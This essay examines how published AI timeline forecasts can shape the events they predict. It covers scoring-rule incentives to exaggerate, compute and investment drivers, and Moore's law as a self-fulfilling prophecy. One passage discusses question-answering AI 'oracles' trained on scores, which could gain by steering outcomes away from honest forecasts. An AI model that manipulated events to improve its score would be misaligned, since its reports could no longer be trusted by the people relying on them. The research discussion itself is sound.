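The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon should not have treated votes as continuous. An election has a whole number of voters, so its possible results are separate points, and a function defined on separate points may have no point where forecast and result agree. Simon published a reply that year. A natural defence of his proof is that treating a large number of votes as continuous is a good approximation.

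Suppose changing the announced total by one vote never changes the real total by more than three. Then even if no announcement is exactly right, at least one will be within two votes of the result. Aubert's objection is therefore correct but makes little difference in a large election. It matters even less for AI timelines, because a forecaster can announce any probability between 0 and 1.

Critics of Simon's proof also argued that mathematics alone can't establish facts about society, and that the proof is unnecessary because some published election forecasts have come true. But Simon was answering the claim that people's reactions make accurate public forecasts impossible in principle. A proof is a reasonable way to do that, and it didn't need to show that any real forecast was accurate.

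A more serious problem with applying the theorem is that forecasters need to know $f$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe them, so an accurate forecast may exist that nobody can find.

In the investment example, suppose the forecaster thinks that $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$ and so announces 50%. If investors respond only half as strongly as she thinks, so that $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p$, the true chance is 35%. An announcement of about 29% would have been accurate. Her forecast would be wrong because she overestimated her own influence, even if she understood the technology perfectly.

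Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When several forecasts are accurate, or none

A continuous response can have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example in which a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The response is

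$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

which is roughly S-shaped and has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, they panic and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other, although the bank certainly does.

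The 60% forecast is also accurate, but it is unstable. If the newspaper announces 50% and keeps correcting its forecast to match the new chance, the forecast will slowly fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast will rise to 90%. A small difference in the first announcement can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

Palacio-Vera explains that predicting a bank run encourages panic because depositors want to do what they expect others to do, whereas predicting heavy traffic reduces it because drivers want to avoid the road they expect others to take. He finds that when everyone wants to do what others do and fully believes the forecaster, her public forecast can be accurate even if her private one isn't, so she needs credibility most.

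If $f$ isn't continuous, there may be no accurate forecast at all. Suppose a government has promised to slow AI development if a panel of forecasters gives a milestone at least a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date. The response might be

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } p < 0.5, \\ 0.1 & \text{if } p \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

If the panel announces 49%, the government does nothing and the chance is 90%. If it announces 50%, the government acts and the chance is 10%. No number the panel announces can be right, and even the closest one, 50%, is 40 percentage points too high.

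This example is more realistic than it looks, because people often act only when a number crosses a threshold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel, who argued in 1995 that real social reactions aren't continuous and that the 1954 theorem rarely applies.

If officials have some discretion, their response isn't perfectly predictable, and $f$ may fall steeply instead of jumping. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 90% at an announcement of 49% to 10% at an announcement of 51%. An announcement of 50% is then accurate, but if the panel announces 49.5%, the true chance is 70%. The theorem applies again, but it doesn't help the panel much, because a mistake of half a percentage point in the announcement leaves the forecast more than 20 points off.

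The panel can make its record look better by choosing its forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can pass a wide range of calibration tests even if the response to a forecast changes abruptly. In the government example, the panel could toss a coin each time to decide whether to announce 50% or a number just below it. The event would happen about half the time, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who grouped them together, even though each was about 40 points away from the true chance.

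### Why scores stop rewarding honesty

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters can't change how often the event happens. The usual theory of scoring makes this assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. If the forecast affects the event, the expected Brier score becomes

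$$B(p) = \big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1 - f(p)\big).$$

The first term is still the penalty for bad calibration. The second measures the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster can now reduce by announcing a number that makes the event more predictable.

For $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, this simplifies to

$$B(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2.$$

The accurate forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. The best is 0.20, which the forecaster can get by announcing either 0% or 100%. If she announces 100%, the true chance is 80%, so she has exaggerated by 20 points. Her expected score still improves because raising the chance from 50% to 80% makes the outcome easier to predict.

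*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves a more general result of this kind, in which the only forecast that remains accurate after it is announced has the worst score. If the event's probability changes in a straight line with the announced forecast, and the two are equal at 50%, this happens when the slope is more than one half. Announcing a forecast further from 50% then makes the event predictable enough to improve the score, despite the loss of accuracy.

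The logarithmic score makes total exaggeration too risky, because a forecaster who says 100% gets an infinitely bad score if the event doesn't happen. But it still rewards some exaggeration. With the same response, her best announcement is about 84% (or 16%), and if she announces 84%, the true chance is 70%.

If the forecast is self-defeating, the incentive to exaggerate disappears. With $f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, the accurate forecast is again 50%, but now

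$$B(p) = 0.8 - 2.2p + 2.2p^2,$$

which is lowest at 50%. The best-scoring forecast is also the honest one.

This agreement is a coincidence. At any fixed point, the slope of $B$ is $f'(p)(1-2p)$, where $f'(p)$ is how strongly the event responds to a small change in the announcement. The slope is zero only if the response is flat or the fixed point is exactly 50%. At any other fixed point, a forecaster could improve her expected score by moving slightly away from the accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that rewards only honest forecasts when forecasts can't affect the event) can fail in this way. Under fairly mild assumptions about the response, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it's 0% or 100%.

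For the Brier score, we can also work out how large the dishonesty will be. If the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If raising the announced probability by one percentage point raises the true chance by 0.1 points ($f'(p) = 0.1$), and the forecaster's best announcement is 90%, the true chance is 86%. The best announcement is too extreme when forecasts are self-fulfilling and too close to 50% when they are self-defeating. Forecasters with almost no influence have almost no reason to be dishonest, so this mainly matters for people whose forecasts influence governments or move large amounts of money.

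The table compares several responses. The last column gives the true chance after the forecaster has made the best-scoring announcement.

| Response | Accurate forecast | Best forecast for the Brier score | True chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.6p$ (self-fulfilling) | 50% | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% |
| $0.45 + 0.3p$ (self-fulfilling) | 64% | 75% | 67.5% |
| $0.8 - 0.6p$ (self-defeating) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
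| $1 - 0.6p$ (self-defeating) | 62.5% | 59% | 65% |
| Bank run | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Government threshold | None | 50% | 10% |

The bank run is the most worrying case in the table. The newspaper could accurately announce a 10% chance of a run and get an expected score of 0.09, but it could improve that to 0.05 by announcing that a run is certain, which would probably destroy the bank. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that ordinary scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

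### Stable and optimal forecasts

The two middle columns of the table correspond to a distinction in machine learning. In an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied computer models whose predictions affect the people they describe. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

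Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction stable if it's the best one for the outcomes that follow from publishing it. They call it optimal if it has the best expected score once we allow for its effect on those outcomes. For a single probability with a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point. The second row of the table is a version of their biased-coin example, in which 64% is stable and 75% is optimal.

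Engineers can often reach a stable prediction by repeatedly refitting a model to the latest data, as long as the data respond mildly enough to the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because people see nothing in the resulting data that would make them revise the prediction. They also distinguish learning, or predicting current conditions better, from steering, or changing conditions to make them easier to predict. A forecaster's score could improve through either.

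Oesterheld and colleagues were interested in AI systems built only to answer questions, sometimes called oracles, which people might train to score well. They simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated responses to the forecast. In half of the simulations, the best-scoring forecast was more than about 0.08 from the true probabilities, measured as straight-line distance. This was a toy model, so we can't infer from it how dishonest a real forecaster would be.

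One scoring rule does make forecasts of yes-or-no questions almost honest, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But it's impractical because it rewards accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. To pay a human expert this way, you might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way the world might respond to the forecast. This limitation applies to a full AI timeline, which has a possible outcome for every year.

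A more practical solution is to make sure no forecaster benefits much from her own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in a prediction market settles near a fixed point if each trader affects it only slightly. This is reassuring about AI questions on sites where many people trade, but the price may still affect the event, and the market could settle on a fixed point that's bad for everyone else.

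### What a good record proves

Good calibration is evidence of foresight only if the forecast didn't affect the outcome. If an analyst announces a 90% chance of a run on each of ten banks, and all of them respond as in the bank-run example, she should expect nine runs and a Brier score of 0.09. A rival who announced 10% for ten identical banks would expect one run and the same score. Both are perfectly calibrated and score as well as someone who can tell which banks are in trouble, even though neither has provided any information about the banks' condition before the announcements.

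Self-defeating forecasts have the opposite problem, because a warning can look like a mistake if people act on it. Suppose a forecaster announces an 80% chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident this year. The government responds with a safety programme that cuts the chance to 5%, and no accident happens. Her Brier score is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%, even if 80% was the correct probability had the government done nothing.

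The quiet year isn't a success for the forecast either. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of an accident without the programme at only 10%, and agreed that the programme would cut it to 5%. Both forecasters then gave a 95% chance to what happened, so we can't use the outcome to judge who was right. If the government had done nothing, a year without an accident would have favoured the sceptic by 4.5 to 1, because he gave it a 90% chance and the other forecaster gave it 20%.

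In practice, we often don't know whether a warning made any difference. If we think there's a 50% chance that the programme worked as intended and a 50% chance that it did nothing, the quiet year favours the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1. This is weak evidence, but a forecaster who keeps making warnings that don't come true should gradually lose credibility unless she can show that people acted on them.

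Buck's conditions suggest she would have to show that people heard the warning, believed it, and did something because of it that they wouldn't have done anyway. She would also have to show that what they did could have prevented the event. Without these requirements, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning had worked.

The same difficulty applies to scientific theories. Palacio-Vera notes that people's belief in a prediction can make a false one come true or a correct one fail. If a model of AI progress predicts a date and companies change their plans to fit it, AI arriving on that date is much weaker evidence for the model than if nobody had read the prediction.

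A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by attaching conditions. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they set no matching condition for a speed-up. If investors read their forecast and spent enough extra money to bring a Superhuman AI Researcher forward from 2028 to 2027, the forecast would look correct.

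## How much do the dates depend on the money being spent?

The more AI's progress comes from spending, the further extra money could bring a milestone forward. Any forecast that extends a recent trend assumes some level of future spending on chips, data centres and staff, but many forecasters don't state it. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so readers can't tell from their forecast what would happen if investors stopped paying for it.

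The assumption is easiest to see in effective compute, which is the product of three quantities. Let $S$ be the money a developer spends on compute in a year, $H$ the number of operations each dollar buys, and $A$ the efficiency of its algorithms compared with those of some starting year. Effective compute is then $S \times H \times A$. If the three grow each year by factors of $s$, $h$ and $a$, a milestone that needs $K$ times today's effective compute will take

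$$T = \frac{\ln K}{\ln(s\,h\,a)}$$

years to reach.

Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the largest AI systems use now. The table uses illustrative inputs to show how long it would take to reach that amount at several growth rates. It combines spending and cheaper chips into a single figure for compute.

| Growth in compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait |
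|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 3.4 years |
| 5 times | 2 times | 10 times | 4 years |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 6.4 years |
| 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times | About 9 years |

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending therefore has to grow about 3.8-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold, but only about 8% a year for compute to grow 1.4-fold. In the last two rows, then, AI budgets have almost stopped growing, and cutting them would make the wait even longer. In the first row, spending accounts for half of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, algorithms for about 40% and cheaper chips for 10%.

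### Better algorithms also need compute

The table treats compute and algorithms as separate, but researchers need compute to try out new algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in *Power demands of frontier AI training* that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's electricity. If funding cuts lead to fewer experiments, algorithms will probably improve more slowly too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this implies for METR's time horizon. In their model the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve according to

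$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\beta}X^{\lambda},$$

where $X$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher $\beta$ means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if the right-hand side stays constant, so their growth rate has to be $\lambda/\beta$ times that of experimental compute. If compute starts growing half as fast, algorithms and the time horizon soon do too.

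This makes a big difference to the worked example. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year only because compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year. If compute growth falls to a factor of 1.4 a year, algorithms will improve by a factor of only about 1.26 a year, and the wait will be 16 years instead of the 6.4 or 9 in the table.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On average, ten times as much compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest systems, and the team estimated many of the horizons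 from other benchmarks rather than measuring them directly.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI in the model reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If extra compute also becomes less useful as systems get larger, the delay for a one-week task at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

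The exact dates are already outdated. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, while the study used METR's older seven-month trend, and OpenAI has raised its spending plans. It matters more whether a shortage of researchers also holds back progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute does, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI makes runaway progress by improving its own algorithms without needing more compute. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could multiply far faster than human researchers, so the study's projected delays apply only until AI can do much of the research.

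One estimate is that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37. With a range that wide, the same budget could lead to either slow or very fast progress.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's staff also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat. They thought that companies would partly offset the slowdown by investing more in algorithms, and that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

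### Can compute keep growing until 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether shortages of power, chips or data, or unavoidable delays within the computation itself, would stop the compute used in training runs from growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that this growth could probably continue to 2030, when a developer could train a system with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. That estimate doesn't include gains from better algorithms. The Decoder reported that power and chips were the biggest obstacles.

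It's also an estimate of what is technically feasible, and someone would still have to pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment can keep growing too. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It also mentions that automated research could make progress faster than the trend.

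Larger data centres take longer to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives this as a reason to expect slower growth in compute. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. A company that wants ten times as much compute must therefore commit the money earlier, when it knows less about whether the investment will pay off.

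So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that they had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will use about 80% of it within five years, and after that their compute can't grow much faster than the world's. Fourfold growth would then require AI companies to more than double their capital spending every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

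The industry isn't growing that fast. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", he wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. His concern is how much extra compute improves a system's abilities. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to produce the same gain as giving a system 100 times as much compute to answer each question. Developers could make increases that large while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget, but it no longer is. His argument assumes that nobody finds a much more efficient way to do this training.

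*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that six years' worth of scaling would take 20 to 25 years. Developers would also run out of natural text to train on at about the same time. This warning applies only if AI hasn't reached some crucial level of ability by then, so it doesn't conflict with a forecast that AI will automate research in 2027.

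### From expectations to chips and back

Spending depends on what people expect from AI. Investors who expect more capable systems also expect more revenue, so they lend and invest more. Companies buy compute with the money, and the compute makes their systems more capable. A published timeline can affect what investors expect.

These effects multiply, so one weak effect weakens the whole loop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a baseless 10% rise in expected ability raises expected revenue by 8%, investment by 6.4% and compute by 5.1%. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, 5.1% more training compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 2.3%. If expectations then rose by another 2.3%, the loop would repeat with a smaller effect, and all the rounds together would lengthen the time horizon by about 3%, or about one-third of the original rise in expectations.

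Of the four links, the one from compute to ability has the most direct evidence. Investment clearly buys compute too, but some of the money goes to higher prices. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Companies also can't always spend the money they have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because its suppliers were late delivering capacity.

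There is good evidence that expected revenue attracts investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's chips and data centres. They arranged much of it in early 2026, before the company's annualized revenue jumped from about $9 billion to over $47 billion, so they were lending against expected growth.

Most of them wanted protection, though. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected part, which gets repaid last. They didn't need any view about AGI to lend the money, only to believe that Anthropic or Broadcom would pay for five years.

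There is much less evidence that forecasts of AI's abilities cause investors to expect more revenue. AI's abilities and AI companies' sales have risen together, so investors may be extrapolating from sales alone.

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports figures from the filing. OpenAI is still private, so reporters rely on other sources. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) use what OpenAI tells investors, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relies on unnamed people.

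| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance, collected by Fitzgerald |
| The same companies, July–September 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Company results, collected by Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before | Regulatory filing, reported by Financial Express |
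| Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all for compute | $895 billion | Regulatory filing, reported by Financial Express |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Investor documents cited by the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Playtech |
| OpenAI's compute plan | $600 billion in February, $856 billion in July | Figures given to investors, reported by Stan |
| Cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed people, relayed by CNA |
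| OpenAI's expected revenue in 2027 | $105 billion | Unnamed people, relayed by CNA |

OpenAI's revenue is particularly uncertain. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $10 billion a quarter. The capital spending figures are also a poor guide to any one developer's budget, because the four companies build data centres for many other customers and uses. Epoch estimates that the five leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

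Anthropic has committed to buy compute worth about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. To cover these commitments, its annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue grew about 2.5 times between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only about 1.5 times between the second and third. If growth keeps slowing, the company may struggle to pay for the compute.

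Investors became more sceptical in the autumn, but Anthropic raised over $107 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its value fell from about $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.5 trillion by early December, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). Alphabet still expects to spend markedly more in 2027 than in 2026, while the cloud company Oracle expects its spending to fall in its 2029 financial year, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

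The doubts haven't yet led to large cuts, but they may matter more from now on. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists the analysis). The more these companies rely on outside money, the more their plans depend on what lenders and shareholders expect.

### What do investors expect?

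Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as evidence about AI timelines because investors lose money if they are wrong. But if investors rely on published forecasts, a forecaster who cites their spending is partly counting the same opinion twice. Some investors also have other reasons to invest. The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale included Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, which sell chips or computing capacity to AI companies and can profit from AI spending even if AGI is decades away.

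Interest rates may be a better guide to what markets expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be much higher if markets expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A standard version of the model is

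$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth in consumption, and $\theta$ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

If impatience is 1%, $\theta$ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, ordinary growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction to ordinary growth raises the rate from 3% to 8%. Long-term real rates were far below 8% in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

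Critics doubt that bond prices reveal so much. Few bond traders may have thought seriously about AGI, and those who have can't profit from being right about extinction. A defender can reply that traders don't need to wait for AGI, because a bet on higher rates pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. A more serious problem is that the gains from growth may not reach everyone. If most go to the owners of AI companies, workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.

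The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US bond yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple model like the one above, falling yields mean that investors came to expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. That would be an odd response to better AI, so either the releases disappointed investors or the model leaves out something important.

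Bond yields were rising in autumn 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), but inflation, government debt and AI companies' own borrowing could all have contributed. If expectations of AGI also raised rates, they would have made data centres more expensive to finance. One extra percentage point on $34.5 billion of debt adds $345 million a year in interest. Higher rates could therefore partly offset the effect of those expectations on investment.

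### Which dates would move most?

A fall in funding would delay distant milestones more than near ones, because companies would still receive chips they had already paid for. Suppose effective compute grows 15 times a year for two years, then slows to 2.8 times a year. A milestone that needs 100 times today's effective compute arrives after 1.7 years, before the slowdown. One that needs 10,000 times arrives after 5.7 years, instead of 3.4 without the slowdown.

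If spending slowed, the dates from compute-based models like Cotra's would move the most, because those models calculate the date directly from spending. Extrapolations of METR's time horizon don't include spending, but their dates would also move, because extrapolating a constant doubling time means assuming that whatever caused the earlier doublings will continue. AI might still complete one-month tasks at 50% success by 2028, but the dates for longer tasks and higher success rates depend much more on spending. It's harder to tell how surveys and crowd forecasts would change, because nobody knows what funding the respondents assumed.

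The AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Slower budget growth would probably move this date the least, because it is so close and the forecast depends heavily on AI speeding up research. In the worked example, if AI researchers improved algorithms tenfold each year, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year even if compute grew only 1.4-fold. The wait would be 3.5 years, almost the same as with rapidly growing budgets.

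That requires AI researchers to make progress without many more experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is some evidence that researchers could make such progress. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year. Nobody has yet shown that AI can greatly speed up research at a company whose compute has stopped growing. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model so that a company must train a new system before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely.

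The group's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, were made before METR's study of Anthropic. They depend on future spending to different degrees. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, by which time companies will mostly be using chips and data centres they have already ordered. Lifland's median was January 2030, so half of his probability fell after that date, in years for which most companies haven't yet set budgets.

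## Have forecasts and targets shaped earlier technologies?

The effect of expectations on spending is easier to study in older technologies, because we know how they turned out. Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped cause the outcome it predicted.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in a magazine article how many components would fit on a chip ten years later. The number had been doubling every year, so he extended the trend from about 60 components to about 64,000. He mainly wanted to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap. He told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview, that he had no real idea how precise the forecast was. It turned out to be very good. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, reports that a memory chip due out in 1975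 had almost 65,000 components.

Moore then predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years. Schaller gives the new figure as 18 months, but Moore told Gibbs he had never said that. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months produces about 10,000-fold growth, compared with about 1,000-fold for doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law is several laws that replaced each other as the industry changed. Some of its reputation for accuracy therefore comes from people revising it.

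Still, chips kept improving at roughly this pace for decades, and Moore thought the forecast was partly responsible. Schaller quotes him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Every chipmaker expected its competitors to keep up with the forecast, so it spent whatever it took to do the same. Intel, which Moore co-founded, spent about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, and Moore estimated that the whole industry spent $20–30 billion a year. According to Bits&Chips, Carver Mead, an engineer who showed Moore's plots to companies and the military, said the law was really about "people's belief in the future".

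Moore also had commercial reasons to spread that belief. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore used the law to push his own engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. But Intel couldn't keep up with the law's pace alone, because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. So Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and helped set up shared roadmaps.

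### How a roadmap coordinates companies

A new generation of chips needs machines that print finer patterns, chemicals that respond to the light those machines use, and instruments that can find smaller defects. Different companies make these things, and each has to start work years before it can sell anything. A company that finishes on time may earn nothing if another is three years late.

Suppose a supplier has to spend $200 million to develop a machine that will bring in $500 million if everything else is ready, and nothing otherwise. It should invest only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other suppliers will be ready. If every supplier puts the chance at 30%, none invests, and their pessimism turns out to be justified. If a shared schedule raises all their estimates to 80%, they all invest, and the new chips probably arrive. Like the bank run described earlier, this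 situation has two stable outcomes, one in which people expect success and one in which they expect failure.

The American Semiconductor Industry Association began producing a national roadmap in the early 1990s, and industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined an international version later that decade. The roadmaps covered about the next 15 years and listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when. Their editors coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to meet it, so suppliers and university researchers could see which problems needed work.

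Companies treated the roadmap's dates as deadlines to beat. The 1994 edition expected chips with features of 0.18 micrometres in 2001, but the 1997 edition moved that date to 1999. Moore told Gibbs that each company tried to get ahead of the predicted pace, so publishing a date may have helped the chips arrive sooner. Demand for personal computers was also growing quickly, which could explain some of the acceleration.

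The curve also helped competitors. Moore joked that it was the best thing he ever did for Japan's chipmakers. The industry had seemed to move almost at random until they understood that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last. Then they knew what to build, and they became formidable.

### What would have happened without it?

Moore found the trend in data from before 1965, and the roadmaps appeared about 25 years later, so neither his forecast nor the roadmaps created it. Smaller transistors were cheaper, faster and used less power, so chipmakers would have wanted to shrink them even without Moore's article. Progress would probably have been slower and less regular without a shared schedule, but nobody has a good estimate of how much slower.

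The end of the international roadmap gives some evidence of how much expectations could do. By the mid-2000s, chips could no longer run much faster without overheating, so shrinking transistors brought fewer benefits. Factories also became more expensive. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but by 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to make them. Three companies can arrange their plans directly with suppliers and have less reason to share them with everyone else. The last edition of the roadmap came out in 2016, and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, replaced the roadmap with a broader one.

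Intel wanted to keep up with Moore's law and planned to make its 10-nanometre chips in 2016, but it didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. Its engineers had the money and strongly believed the law would hold, but the manufacturing was harder than they had expected.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The industry followed Moore's curve even though no law or contract required it to. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente explained how a forecast can bind people in this way. Researchers see an opportunity and promise results to win support. If funders and colleagues accept the promise, they put it on their agenda and make plans that depend on it. The researchers then have to deliver, even if they meant only that something might be possible.

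*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) brings together this kind of work. It describes how shared expectations attract money, give different organisations a common direction and define people's roles. A promise can also protect a project for a few years, because funders know that results will take time. But disappointment can damage the credibility of a whole field. The paper also notes that the people closest to the research are often more aware of its uncertainties than its funders are.

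Making promises about a technology can help it or hurt it. Chipmakers kept their promises, and each success made the next promise more believable. AI researchers in the 1980s made promises that were much harder to keep.

### The Fifth Generation

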